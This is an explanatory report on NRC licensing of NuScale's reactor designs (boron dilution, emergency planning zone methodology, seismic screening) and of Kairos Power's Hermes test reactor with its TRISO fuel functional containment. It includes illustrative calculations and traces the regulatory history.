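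By then the ACRS had recommended approval in its final report of 29 July, while asking for a stronger technical basis for recovery and a PRA that included boron dilution. The staff did not think the PRA needed to include it, since their assessment predicted no core damage. In October, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020) described three ways that refilling could sweep unmixed water into the core. To March-Leuba's knowledge, nobody had fully analysed them. In one, operators add borated water correctly and the core stays shut down until the rising level restores natural circulation and the returning flow carries in a pocket of diluted water from around the steam generators. He thought the analysis could reasonably wait for a complete plant design, but should be done before a combined licence was issued. In November the ACRS (2020) formally disagreed with three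 of the staff's responses on boron and put the matter off until a company applied for a licence.

### A different and slower return to power

NuScale also needed an exemption from General Design Criterion 27, which concerns the combined ability of control rods and added boron to keep the reactor under control. It needed the exemption because American analysts assume that the most effective control rod assembly sticks outside the core, not because of boron moving around the vessel. NuScale's reactor has only 16 assemblies, and the company complained that losing one of them is a much harsher assumption than losing one of the AP1000's 53.

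With that assembly stuck, a module can restart if three conditions are met. The fuel must be near the end of its cycle, when the coolant contains little boron. The core must be cold, because cold water slows neutrons more effectively and so strengthens the reaction. And 24 to 36 hours must pass so that xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, can decay. The reactor then slowly returns to at most 2% of full power, about 3 MW. At that level the fuel stays cool, and operators have a day or two to free the rod or add boron.

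The staff and most ACRS members accepted this because the sequence is improbable and its consequences are negligible. Some members thought NuScale should have strengthened its safety-grade equipment instead of asking for an exemption. All of them agreed that the exemption should not set a precedent. It covers only a restart with a rod stuck out, not the restart with all rods inserted that Lu feared.

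### What the certification left open

The NRC normally gives a certified design "finality", meaning that it treats the safety questions it has resolved as closed when a company later applies to build the plant. The staff withheld finality from three parts of the NuScale design.

- **Steam generator tubes.** Water boils inside NuScale's coiled tubes, and its flow can surge back and forth in what engineers call density wave oscillations. These could wear the tubes out. Some ACRS members wanted NuScale to finish this work before it received any approval.
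- **Combustible gas monitoring.** To sample the containment air for hydrogen after an accident, operators would have to send it through fairly large pipes outside the containment that are not safety-grade. The pipes might leak radioactive material, or the hydrogen might explode in them.
- **The shield wall.** The staff also left the design of this radiation barrier for a later applicant to settle.

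Boron was not on the list because the staff had accepted the design as it stood and left only the recovery procedures for later. The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) took effect on 21 February 2023, and the rule was still in the online Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026 (eCFR, *Appendix G to Part 52*).

### How the larger module dealt with boron

By the time the certification took effect, NuScale had applied for approval of a more powerful version, the US460, which has up to six modules, each producing 250 MW of heat and 77 MW of electricity. The higher power causes more decay heat and faster boiling, so boron would separate sooner. According to the NRC's *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*, a draft chapter of the staff's evaluation, the design still needs no electrical power to cope with design basis accidents, and it has four emergency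 valves instead of five, two for venting and two for recirculation.

NuScale added more holes and slots to the riser, at several heights. It also put baskets of boron oxide pellets in the containment, much as Lu had recommended. Steam condenses on the containment wall, and the water dissolves the pellets as it runs over them on its way back to the reactor, so the returning water is no longer pure. The baskets need no valve, signal or operator. NuScale no longer requested the Criterion 27 exemption. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) also covers most of the other matters left over from 2020.

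| Concern in 2020 | What NuScale did | ACRS view in May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boron dilution after the emergency valves open | More riser holes; boron baskets | Resolved |
| Reliability of the emergency valves | Completed the qualification tests | Resolved |
| Wear of steam generator tubes | A limit on total time in oscillating flow, plus tube inspections | Acceptable; the first module must show that it works |
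| Combustible gas monitoring | A passive device that combines hydrogen with oxygen; an exemption from monitoring | Resolved |
| Shield wall | Not discussed in the report | None given |

Tube wear remains a problem. NuScale did not show that it could avoid the oscillations, so the owner will count the hours each module operates with them. The estimated frequency of core damage rose slightly, while that of large releases fell a great deal, partly because NuScale added narrow sections to some pipes to limit how much coolant can escape through a break outside the containment.

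The NRC granted the US460 a standard design approval, rather than a certification, on 29 May 2025, ahead of schedule (NRC, 2025).

The boron problem suggests that simple hardware can need complicated analysis. Removing the pumps left NuScale's design with fewer parts that could fail, which helped give it a very low core damage frequency in its PRA. But the pumps would also have kept the coolant mixed, so without them analysts had to work out where the boron would go, hour by hour, in every kind of accident. NuScale's list of failures did not help with that, because boron can separate from steam without any component failing.

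The repair is simple, a basket of boron pellets, but the owner must keep the quantity of boron between two limits. According to the NRC review papers, too little would leave the core short of shutdown margin, while too much could come out of solution as a solid during long cooling. The analysis also depends on the size and form of the pellets, which affect how they dissolve. To check NuScale's calculations, the staff ran detailed simulations of the flow and concluded that the boron would mix well enough. The smallest calculated margin to a restart was still small. The ACRS accepted it because NuScale had made several cautious assumptions, but asked the company to quantify them and recommended that owners demonstrate the margin again at each refueling.

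## NuScale's emergency planning zone: from ten miles to the site boundary

Authorities plan how they would shelter or evacuate people within about ten miles of each large American nuclear plant. NuScale argued that its modules don't need such a large zone because they are small and their accidents would develop slowly. It asked the NRC, alongside its design application, to approve a method for calculating a smaller zone, which could end at the plant's site boundary. The NRC accepted the method in 2022, almost seven years after NuScale first submitted it, and much of the argument late in the review was about earthquakes.

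### Where the ten miles came from

In 1976 a group of state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the worst accident that local governments should plan for. The NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up a task force, which declined to pick one. Its report, *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (NUREG-0396; Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978), described choices that ran from no planning to planning for the worst accident physically possible. The task force instead looked at a range of accidents and asked how far out prepared action would reduce people's doses. It recommended planning out to about ten miles for the airborne plume and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water.

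The task force compared doses with the EPA's protective action guides, the projected doses at which officials should start to protect the public (now 1 to 5 rem). Even in bad weather, doses from a design basis accident could exceed the guides only within ten miles. In the milder core melt accidents, doses beyond ten miles would also stay below the guides. In the worst accidents, action within ten miles would substantially reduce early injuries and deaths, and officials would extend their response farther out if necessary.

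The task force set the planning distance by judgement and used WASH-1400, the NRC's 1975 study of reactor accident risks, mainly to confirm it. It considered choosing a probability below which planning would not be worthwhile, but rejected the idea, partly because governments do not plan for other emergencies that way. Collins and colleagues wrote that radiological planning was "a matter of prudence rather than necessity".

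After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC wrote both distances into its rules in 1980. The rules also allowed it to set other distances case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for reactors of up to 250 MW thermal. NuScale's original 160 MW module qualifies for that exception, and the later US460 module is right at the limit. Large passive plants such as the AP1000 do not qualify. NRC staff examined whether such designs warranted simpler emergency planning (NRC, 1997), but the ten-mile rule stayed.

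### How much of the reduction comes from size

A smaller core contains less radioactive material. As a rule of thumb, the dose from a plume near the ground falls with distance to the power 1.5, so the distance at which the dose reaches a given limit changes with the size of the release as follows:

r = r₀ × (S / S₀)^(2/3)

If r₀ is ten miles for a large plant of 3,400 MW thermal and the release S is proportional to thermal power, the radius for one 160 MW module is r = 10 × (160 / 3,400)^(2/3) ≈ 1.3 miles. Small size accounts for most of the reduction, but it does not bring the zone down to a site boundary a few hundred metres away. The rest has to come from showing that a smaller share of the material would escape, or that the worst accidents are too rare to count.

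The same formula shows why NuScale could not treat its modules one at a time. The twelve modules total 1,920 MW, and if they all released their material together, the distance would be about 6.8 miles.

NuScale argued for the rest of the reduction on the basis of its passive cooling and slower releases. There was also a commercial reason to shrink the zone, since a developer can much more easily replace an old coal plant or sell heat to a factory next door if the surrounding towns do not need evacuation plans.

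### From a list of accidents to a distance

The method in NuScale's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2022) has an applicant work through these steps.

1. Compile the core damage sequences from a PRA that covers all internal and external hazards and all operating modes.
2. Screen the earthquake sequences separately, using a threshold that NuScale keeps confidential.
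3. Keep every other sequence with an estimated frequency of at least 1E-7 per module-year, or once in ten million years. If the estimate lies between 1E-8 and 1E-7, keep the sequence only if the upper end of its uncertainty range (the 95th percentile) reaches 1E-7. Drop anything rarer.
4. Look for accidents that a shared cause could spread to several modules. Keep the non-seismic ones that reach 1E-7, and all the multi-module earthquake sequences that survived step 2.
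5. Sort the sequences by whether the containment stays intact, and check other sources of radiation such as the spent fuel pool.
6. Calculate the source term of each sequence. Add the design basis source term, a standard release that every applicant must include.
7. Calculate doses at each distance, and take the smallest distance at which all the dose criteria hold. The zone cannot be smaller than the site.

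Applicants must also review the plant's defence in depth and the main uncertainties in the PRA, although neither review has a numerical pass mark.

The dose calculation is cautious. It assumes that a person stands outdoors in the most exposed direction and neither shelters nor leaves, according to NuScale's slides, *Emergency Planning Zone (EPZ), Licensing Topical Report (LTR), ACRS Subcommittee Meeting* (2022). The exposure lasts 96 hours for the two lower limits and 24 hours for the acute dose.

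| Type of accident | Dose limit at the edge of the zone |
| --- | --- |
| Design basis source term | 1 rem in average weather; 5 rem in 95th percentile weather |
| Core damage with the containment intact | 1 rem in average weather; 5 rem in 95th percentile weather |
| Core damage with the containment failed or bypassed | 200 rem acute whole-body dose |

NuScale's summary gives the first two limits as "1 to 5 rem", while the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022) gives 1 rem. Both describe the same criteria, which use the range in the EPA's guides. NuScale applies 1 rem to average weather and 5 rem to unusually unfavourable weather. It calls 1 rem the primary criterion and 5 rem mainly a confirmation, and the committee quoted only the 1 rem limit.

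The 200 rem limit comes from the 1978 work, where it marked the threshold for early injury. It is far more lenient than the other limits. If containment failed in an accident, someone just outside the zone could receive nearly 200 times the dose at which EPA guidance starts to call for protective action, and the zone would still meet the criterion.

### An invented example

Suppose a plant's site boundary is 0.25 miles from the reactor and doses fall with distance to the power 1.5, as before. The design basis source term already meets its dose limits at the boundary, and the PRA contains three other sequences, none of them seismic.

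| Sequence | Frequency per module-year | Containment | Dose at the boundary | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3E-7 | Intact | 1.5 rem in average weather, 6 rem in 95th percentile weather | Kept; meets both limits at 0.33 miles |
| B | 4E-8, with a 95th percentile of 1.6E-7 | Bypassed | 250 rem acute | Kept; meets its limit at 0.29 miles |
| C | 5E-9 | Failed | 1,600 rem acute | Dropped; would meet its limit at 1 mile |

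For sequence A, the average-weather distance is 0.25 × (1.5 / 1)^(2/3) ≈ 0.33 miles. The 5 rem limit is met at 0.28 miles. The zone extends to the larger of the two distances, 0.33 miles, and covers about a third of a square mile, compared with 314 square miles for a ten-mile circle.

Sequence C is by far the worst accident, but its estimated frequency is too low for it to affect the zone. If its true frequency were 20 times the estimate, it would count, and the zone would cover about nine times the area. An error that large is quite possible for an event that nobody has seen.

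NuScale's total core damage frequency for its first design was only 3E-10 per module-year, so no single sequence within that total could reach even 1E-8. Lu's lowest estimate for core damage caused by boron dilution, about 3.3E-7, would have exceeded the cutoff.

The cutoff applies to each sequence in each module separately, so it can hide accumulated risk. It would exclude thirty sequences of 9E-9 per year each, although together they come to 2.7E-7. At a plant with twelve modules, even one such sequence would have a site-wide frequency of about 1.1E-7 per year. NuScale limits the accumulation across sequences by defining each sequence by the failure of whole systems, so an analyst cannot split one accident into several rarer sequences by listing each valve separately.

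### The argument over earthquakes

NuScale first submitted the method on 22 December 2015, and the NRC sent formal questions almost a year later. The dispute about earthquakes began with the second revision in August 2020, in which NuScale proposed to ignore external events that occur less often than once in 100,000 years (1E-5 per year).

The staff objected that NuScale's rule would leave a "risk gap" (Schiller, 2021, *Summary of a Public Meeting with NuScale Power, LLC*). The rule screened earthquakes by how often they occur, but other accidents by how often they damage the core. An earthquake with a frequency of 8E-6 per year and a one in ten chance of damaging a core would result in a core damage frequency of 8E-7 per year. That is eight times the cutoff for other accidents, but the rule would have ignored it. If an earthquake just below the earthquake threshold were certain to damage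 the core, the core damage frequency would be nearly 100 times the cutoff.

NuScale had pointed to an NRC study of a spent fuel pool in an earthquake with a frequency of 1.7E-5 per year. The staff replied that the study covered one plant, was not a PRA and was not meant to set screening criteria. NuScale also argued that the screening removed no risk from the plant, since it only selected a suitable release for planning, and that extreme catastrophes were a poor basis for emergency plans. This argument has some merit, because the 1978 task force did not plan for the worst conceivable accident either, but it did include accidents with large releases. If the plant's other risks are as low as NuScale calculated, leaving out rare earthquakes could exclude most of those accidents.

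At the same meeting, the staff wanted NuScale to consider how far each frequency estimate could be wrong before dropping a sequence. NuScale replied that it had removed such a step from an earlier version at the NRC's request, and offered to put it back. The 95th percentile test in step 3 now accounts for this uncertainty.

The staff also wanted the combined frequency of large releases from all hazards to stay below 1E-6 per year. NuScale expected its plants to meet that goal but thought it was irrelevant to the size of the zone.

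By early 2022 the staff had suggested four ways to close the seismic gap. NuScale proposed a modified version of the third option, and the staff asked for an example calculation to show that it worked (Schiller, *NuScale Topical Report Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure*, 2022). In June NuScale submitted a third revision with a new threshold. By then the staff had committed 3,000 hours to the review (NRC, *Revised Review Schedule for the NuScale Power, LLC, Topical Report*, 2022).

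The staff used their risk gap test to check the new threshold and accepted it. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because the number is confidential. That matters because the ACRS expected earthquakes to dominate the risk from a NuScale plant.

### A method, with no zone attached

The staff attached eight conditions of use to its approval. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards highlighted those on earthquakes. The ground motion expected at the site must stay within the range NuScale designed for, and the seismic threshold is valid only for the plant strength NuScale assumed. An applicant must show that it meets both requirements in its application, and again for the plant as built before it loads fuel.

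The approval covers only NuScale's own light-water designs. In the second revision, the company tried to extend the method to all advanced reactors. The staff pointed out that core damage frequency has little meaning for many designs with other fuels and coolants, and that some have no conventional containment to use in sorting accidents. NuScale (2021) responded by removing those reactors from the method's scope.

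The ACRS supported approval but warned that within about a mile of the reactor, the timing and chemistry of a release and the way air swirls around the buildings may affect doses more than distance does. The method therefore requires extra checks on doses within half a kilometre, where a site-boundary zone would probably end. The committee also warned that justifying a small zone would be different for non-light-water reactors with little operating experience. Their releases may be smaller, but the frequency of severe accidents is more uncertain, and engineering judgement may have to replace some of the calculations.

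The NRC's approval of the method does not set a zone for any site. An applicant has to supply a site, a complete PRA and the dose calculations. The ACRS said it would review the first application, and it expected that review to cover the risk questions still open when the NRC approved NuScale's first design in 2020.

A project by a group of utilities in Utah seemed likely to be the first to use the methodology, and World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* (2022) mentioned that its zone could end at the site boundary. The utilities and NuScale cancelled the project in November 2023, before filing a complete licence application. NuScale's *Understanding Emergency Planning Zones* states that its American plants "are expected to" need a site-boundary zone, but does not claim that any plant has obtained one. The company was still seeking approval for related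 arrangements in July 2025, when it submitted a report on the emergency response organisation for its plants (NuScale, 2025).

### Clinch River and a rule for everyone else

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, secured a similar concession earlier. It wanted an early site permit for small reactors at Clinch River in Tennessee, which would settle questions about the site before the TVA had chosen a reactor. It therefore proposed a method under which the zone would end at the site boundary or at two miles, depending on the design, according to a statement of support from the U.S. Nuclear Industry Council, ClearPath and Third Way.

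The NRC's staff found that the approach gave the same level of protection as the ten-mile zone around large plants. NEI, the industry's trade association, called the preliminary finding a potential breakthrough in *NRC Staff Agrees Small Modular Reactors Won’t Need Large-Scale Emergency Zones*. The Commission granted the permit in December 2019. The TVA still had to show that the reactor it chose would fit the smaller zone, and it later applied to build a BWRX-300 at the site.

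Case-by-case approvals take a long time, as NuScale had found, and the Commission had already told its staff in 2015 to start work on a general rule. That rule, NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), took effect on 18 December 2023, according to GAIN's *NRC Issues Final Rule for Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors*. It added 10 CFR 50.160, which developers can choose to follow instead of the older requirements.

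Morgan Lewis' *NRC Provides Emergency Preparedness Flexibility for SMRs and Advanced Reactors* (2023), a law firm's summary of the new rule, lists the facilities that can use it. Light-water reactors qualify only if each module produces no more than 1,000 MW thermal, four times the limit in the old exception. Non-light-water reactors of any size qualify, as do new research reactors and plants that make medical isotopes. The older rules require site-specific plans built around 16 planning standards, while the new rule sets out what the emergency organisation must be able to do.

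Under the rule, the plume zone covers the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours and where prompt, planned protective action is necessary. The applicant considers how likely each accident is, how it would develop and the weather. This test is simpler than NuScale's, with no separate 200 rem limit for a failed containment. It also leaves more to the reviewer's judgement, because the rule sets no frequency below which the applicant can leave an accident out. Section 50.160, *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors*, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

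### Objections to planning only inside the fence

If a plant's emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary, its owner still needs an emergency plan for the site, but nobody has to prepare a dedicated radiological plan for the people outside. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which normally reviews those offsite plans before the NRC licenses a plant, would have none to review. FEMA objected to this change while the NRC was developing the rule, and Commissioner Jeff Baran voted against the proposed version in 2019. Both argued that general disaster planning cannot adequately replace planning for a radiation release.

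The Commission's majority answered a similar objection in the Clinch River case. It did not think a site-boundary zone removed a layer of defence in depth, because planning would be "appropriately scaled to reflect the potential hazards posed by the facility". Baran had left by the time the Commission decided on the final rule in 2023. The four remaining commissioners all approved it, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator OKs SMR emergency preparedness rule*.

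At the 2021 meeting, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called NuScale's proposal "very dangerous" and said it had no logical process for selecting accidents, as Schiller recorded. He also asked how the NRC would ensure the quality of a PRA from a company that used the older two-step licensing process, which did not require one. The staff replied that anyone using the method would have to meet its conditions, and that the NRC was already writing a PRA requirement into the two-step rules. The third revision and the seismic conditions partly addressed his complaint about accident selection. Sarah Fields of Uranium Watch thought it premature to shrink the zone before anyone had verified the computer models and construction assumptions behind the design. The condition that owners check the finished plant's earthquake resistance addresses some of her concern.

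How well the plant would withstand an earthquake was in dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not* takes up the case of Ma, an NRC engineer who concluded that the reactor building had an "unknown seismic margin" and was probably unsafe. He wanted NuScale to design the building so that it would not collapse in an earthquake stronger than the design-basis earthquake. NRC managers dismissed his dissent in April 2021, replying that Commission policy did not require complete certainty on this point.

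The objection about defence in depth is harder to answer with a better calculation. Emergency planning is meant to protect people if the designers and the regulator have misjudged the plant. The ten-mile zone does this fairly well because it does not depend on each plant's PRA. A zone calculated from the PRA will be too small if the PRA is too optimistic, so one mistake can weaken both the plant's design and the plans for its failure. Supporters of the calculated zone can fairly reply that ten miles was a judgement about much larger reactors, and that applying it to a module with a twentieth of the power is no better justified.

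They can also argue that a slower accident leaves more time to respond. The 1978 task force thought that a major release might begin as little as half an hour after an accident started, and that the plume might take one to four hours to travel ten miles. If a small reactor gives a day or more of warning, local officials may be able to organise an evacuation without a detailed plan. This argument is strongest for a slow loss of cooling on an ordinary day and much weaker for a severe earthquake, which could damage several modules, block roads and cut communications at the same time.

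## Kairos Hermes: fuel particles in place of a containment building

NuScale's planning method sorts accidents by whether the steel containment around the reactor stays intact. Kairos Power, a California company, designed its Hermes test reactor without such a containment. Thin layers of carbon and silicon carbide around each grain of fuel hold most of the radioactive material, and the molten salt coolant holds some of what escapes. The NRC issued a construction permit in December 2023 without granting any exemptions. Kairos still has to supply much of the proof before it can operate the reactor. Hermes is also so small that its approval is limited evidence for a commercial plant.

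### Salt, pebbles and a cooling system that stays on

Hermes will produce 35 MW of heat at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Its coolant is Flibe, a mixture of lithium fluoride and beryllium fluoride. Flibe does not boil at the reactor's operating temperature of up to 650 °C, so the system runs at close to atmospheric pressure. When a pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, hot pressurised water flashes into steam, and the containment building has to withstand the surge in pressure. A broken pipe in Hermes would spill molten salt without causing such a surge.

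The fuel comes in carbon pebbles that float in the salt, each containing many TRISO particles. Dorman (2023), in *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, explained to the Commission how the reactor would shut down and cool itself in the accidents Kairos has identified, without electricity or operators:

1. Electromagnetic clutches hold three shutdown elements above the core. A trip signal or a loss of power releases them, and they fall into the bed of pebbles.
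2. Hot salt rises through the core and sinks along the vessel wall. It passes through fluidic diodes, devices that let liquid flow much more easily in one direction than the other.
3. The vessel wall heats water-filled tubes outside it. The water boils, and the steam escapes outdoors.

The plant holds enough water for seven days of cooling. According to the Way-Wigner formula, a reactor that has run for a year releases as much decay heat in the week after shutdown as it produces in 37 minutes at full power. For Hermes, that is about 78 gigajoules, enough to boil away some 34 tonnes of water, which would roughly fill a small shipping container. A 3,400 MW plant would need about 3,300 tonnes for the same week.

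Above a certain power level, the water system runs all the time, so no valve has to open when an accident starts. A change in the water level would reveal a fault in advance, whereas a check valve on standby in the AP1000 can stick without anyone noticing. But constant cooling can remove too much heat, and the salt could freeze if operators start the system when the fuel is producing little decay heat. The NRC deferred that problem to the operating licence stage.

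### How the particles and the salt hold fission products

The kernel of a TRISO particle is uranium oxycarbide. A porous carbon layer around it gives fission gases room to collect, so pressure builds up slowly. Three dense layers surround the porous one: carbon, then silicon carbide, then carbon again. Kairos counts the kernel and the three dense layers as four barriers and the salt as a fifth.

Most of the evidence for the particles comes from the Advanced Gas Reactor programme, which the US Department of Energy began in 2002. Researchers irradiated particles in a test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory and heated them to accident temperatures. In the first two series of tests, failures rose only slightly at temperatures up to 1,600 °C, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Related to the Kairos Power LLC Construction Permit Application* (2023). In the meeting recorded in the NRC's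 *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Kairos Power Licensing Subcommittee* (2023), David Petti, who chaired the subcommittee, put the failure rate in such accidents at about 1 in 100,000.

A failure rate that low is easier to demonstrate for particles than for a cooling system. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Nobody could run that many tests of a gravity-fed cooling loop, but a modest amount of fuel contains that many particles. The statistics apply only to fuel of the same quality, though, so Kairos has to match the tested specification and inspect what it makes.

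The Idaho tests also leave Kairos to show that the pebbles keep floating, that salt does not damage them, and that they survive handling. The shutdown elements push into the packed bed, which might break pebbles and the particles inside them. The NRC accepted for the permit that this would cause no extra failures, but it will make its final decision when it has the test results.

The salt is a more selective barrier. Caesium and iodine dissolve in it and evaporate slowly. Krypton and other noble gases pass through, and Kairos takes no credit for the salt holding them. The salt also creates a hazard, because neutrons striking it produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The graphite in the core absorbs much of this tritium and can release it when heated.

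### The policy that allows it

American siting rules assume that a reactor has a containment building. For a test reactor, 10 CFR 100.11 requires the applicant to assume a release from the core and apply the "expected demonstrable leak rate from the containment". Applicants for water-cooled power plants have traditionally met this kind of rule by assuming a badly damaged core inside a building that leaks very little.

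In September 2018 the NRC staff proposed a broader approach for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Their paper, SECY-18-0096, defined functional containment as one or more barriers that together keep releases of radioactive material low, whether or not any of them is a building. The designer sets performance targets for each category of event, from normal operation to accidents beyond the design basis, and works out what each barrier must do to meet them. The Commission approved the approach on 4 December 2018.

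Kairos used the idea of functional containment without the paper's system of event categories. The staff accepted the calculated release through the particles and salt as the "leak rate" in the siting rule, so the plant could avoid an exemption despite having no conventional containment. To support the calculated figure, Kairos committed to test the fuel before use, monitor it in operation, and keep measuring the radioactivity of the salt and the gas above it. NuScale, by contrast, had needed several exemptions to remove its safety-grade power supply, because the criteria at issue explicitly required electric power.

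### One accident to cover the others

NRC guidance for research and test reactors lets an applicant analyse a maximum hypothetical accident, an invented event that should release more radioactive material than any credible accident. If the resulting doses are acceptable, the applicant can get a construction permit without calculating the dose from every other accident. The method also doesn't require estimates of how often accidents happen, so it avoids the kind of arguments about frequency cutoffs that NuScale and the NRC had for years.

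Kairos lists the radioactive material in each part of the plant and multiplies it by the fraction that gets through each barrier. Invented figures show how this works. Suppose that 1 particle in 10,000 has a bare kernel, that a tenth of the caesium and krypton leaves those kernels, and that 1 part in 10,000 of the dissolved caesium evaporates from the salt. Kairos engineer Matthew Denman estimated that about 90% of what enters the building gets out, so the shares of the core's inventory that escape are:

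Caesium: 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10,000 × 0.9 = 9 parts in 10 billion

Krypton: 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1 × 0.9 = 9 parts in a million

The fraction of bare kernels appears in both lines. In Kairos's analysis, almost nothing escapes from a particle during the accident if even one coating layer is intact, so the release from the fuel depends mainly on how many particles were defective beforehand. If manufacturing produced ten times as many bare kernels, that part of the release would be ten times as large.

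Several of Kairos's assumptions exaggerate the release:

- All the fuel in the core is at 1,150 °C for the first ten minutes. The fuel's design limit is 1,600 °C.
- The fuel still contains everything it has produced, while the salt already holds the maximum contamination that the licence will allow. This counts some material twice.
- Tritium has built up for ten years at 50 MW without a break, and nearly all of it comes out within about a day.
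- The space above the salt holds nothing back, and the building's air escapes within two hours without filtering.

Other assumptions are more favourable. Kairos assumed that the reactor shuts down, the salt pump stops and the passive cooling works, allowing for a single failure. It also assumed that no further particles fail in the accident. Petti considered this last assumption minor, because Kairos had assumed that roughly 1 in 1,000 particles were defective from the start. If another 1 in 100,000 failed, they would add only about 1% to that number.

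The siting limits are 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. They apply to the dose received over the first two hours at 250 metres from the reactor, and over 30 days at 800 metres. The NRC staff found the calculated doses "substantially below" these limits. In its preliminary emergency plan, Kairos estimates off-site doses of no more than 1 rem to the whole body and 5 rem to the thyroid, the levels at which the EPA's guides call for protective action. These levels are 1/25 and 1/60 of the siting limits.

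Kairos therefore proposed an emergency planning zone that ends at the site boundary, and the staff accepted this in the preliminary plan. The company would still notify the public and the state in an emergency, but it plans no off-site monitoring teams and does not expect to need off-site emergency actions. Test reactors get their zones case by case, so Kairos did not have to use a method like NuScale's.

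### What "maximum" leaves out

The hypothetical accident covers other accidents only if Kairos has identified them properly. Kairos must later show that temperatures and other measures during salt spills, loss of pumping and similar events stay within values derived from the hypothetical accident. If an event has a release path that the hypothetical accident lacks, the company must also calculate the extra dose. It has promised the NRC that it will analyze doses from salt spills, breaks in the pebble-handling system and earthquakes.

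Kairos excludes some worse events altogether, on the grounds that the design prevents them.

| Excluded event | Kairos's reason | What remains to be shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reactor fails to shut down | The elements fall by gravity, and two of the three are enough | That they go far enough into the packed pebbles, fast enough |
| Cooling fails beyond the loss of one train | The system is already running, and the salt has four paths for natural circulation | That the fluidic diodes work as predicted |
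| A large amount of air enters the salt system | The pump and the blower stop automatically | That the steel and graphite withstand air for seven days |
| Water reaches the salt | Double walls, leak detection and separation | That the final layout keeps them apart |

The sharpest exchange at the April 2023 ACRS meeting was about air. Joy Rempe, who chaired the full committee, pointed out that air reacting with hot graphite can produce carbon monoxide, which burns. She had found no analysis of this in the application, and no risk assessment showing that such events were rare. She wanted rough calculations "before you pour concrete", in case the plant needed another system to deal with the gas.

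A Kairos manager answered that the company was already modelling the problem and that the amount of gas depended heavily on the scenario. Petti recalled studies of helium-cooled reactors in which the mixture was usually too lean to burn. Those studies are somewhat reassuring, but Hermes has a different coolant and layout.

Rempe's question is similar to the one about boron in NuScale's reactor. Assuming a very hot accident leaves plenty of margin for errors in the fuel temperature, but it does not show what would happen if gas burned in the building, because the analysis includes no such fire. Using a maximum hypothetical accident removes the need to estimate frequencies, but somebody still has to think of all the mechanisms.

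### What the permit settled

The ACRS recommended the permit on 16 May 2023. It also wanted the operating licence review to cover combustible gas, tritium releases, and workers' exposure to tritium and airborne beryllium, which is toxic. In the NRC's *Response to ACRS Letter on the Kairos Non-Power Reactor Hermes* (2023), the staff agreed to review all of these, but said they would consider beryllium only where it might affect what operators do, because the agency's authority goes no further.

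The staff completed the safety review in 18 months, "well ahead of schedule", according to a press release (NRC, 2023). Kairos had already done much of the preparatory work. Its application relied on eight topical reports, on subjects including the fuel, the salt, the structural materials and the source term, and the 18 months do not include the work on those reports. Also, nobody petitioned to intervene.

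Kairos could have asked the NRC to approve the safety of particular features in the construction permit but did not, and the staff made no such findings. The staff also made no finding on whether control room operators would be adequately protected from radiation, because the design was not far enough along. For the operating licence, Kairos must supply the final accident analyses, the limits on releases from the fuel and on radioactivity in the salt, and a full emergency plan.

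Nine research and development tasks were also outstanding. They included testing the pebbles, the high-temperature steel and the fluidic diodes, and gathering better data on how quickly radioactive substances evaporate from salt. Some of these tasks bear directly on the functional containment. For example, if the substances evaporate faster than the permit analysis assumed, the salt would be a weaker barrier.

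In November 2024 the NRC issued two more construction permits for Hermes 2, a pair of 35 MW reactors that would generate electricity at the same site. The NRC staff's draft evaluation again covered a preliminary design, and the permits extended the approach to more reactors before Hermes had produced any operating data.

Kairos poured the first safety-related concrete for Hermes in 2025. It had told the NRC that it would complete construction by December 2026 at the latest, and had promised to finish the nine research tasks by then. It still needs the operating licence before it can load fuel.

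### From 35 MW to a commercial plant

The rules for test reactors made the case simpler by allowing Kairos to use the maximum hypothetical accident and a quality assurance standard written for research reactors. Kairos argued that this standard suited Hermes because the reactor's large dose margins gave it a "simplified safety case".

The margins also affected which equipment had to be safety-related. Kairos defined safety-related equipment as equipment that keeps the fuel covered with salt, shuts the reactor down, or prevents doses above the siting limits. When the calculated doses are very low, little equipment is needed to keep them below those limits. In a summary published by the NRC, the ACRS wrote that the margins allowed "a unique approach to safety classification". A commercial plant would have to justify its own classification, probably with a PRA.

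Its doses would also be higher. An illustrative 320 MW reactor would be about nine times as powerful as Hermes, so if the same fractions of its radioactive material escaped, the dose at a given distance would be about nine times higher. That dose would stay below 1 rem at the site boundary only if the corresponding dose from Hermes were below about 0.11 rem. Kairos could use a larger site or, with better evidence, replace some of its exaggerated assumptions with more realistic ones.

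Cooling gets harder as well. If the larger core has the same shape and power density, its decay heat grows in proportion to its volume, while the wall that removes the heat grows more slowly:

Heat per square metre of wall = (320/35)^(1/3) ≈ 2.1 times that of Hermes

Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the wall's absolute temperature would have to be about 20% higher. A wall that would have been at 600 °C would reach about 780 °C, leaving little margin below the 816 °C limit for the steel that Kairos discussed with the ACRS. A taller, thinner core or a lower power density would help, but would make the reactor larger and more expensive.

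The particle data should carry over better, because a coating's performance does not depend on the size of the reactor. The data would apply as long as the fuel stays within the tested ranges of temperature and burnup (how much of the uranium has split). X-energy wants to use TRISO fuel in a commercial gas-cooled plant, based partly on the same US tests.

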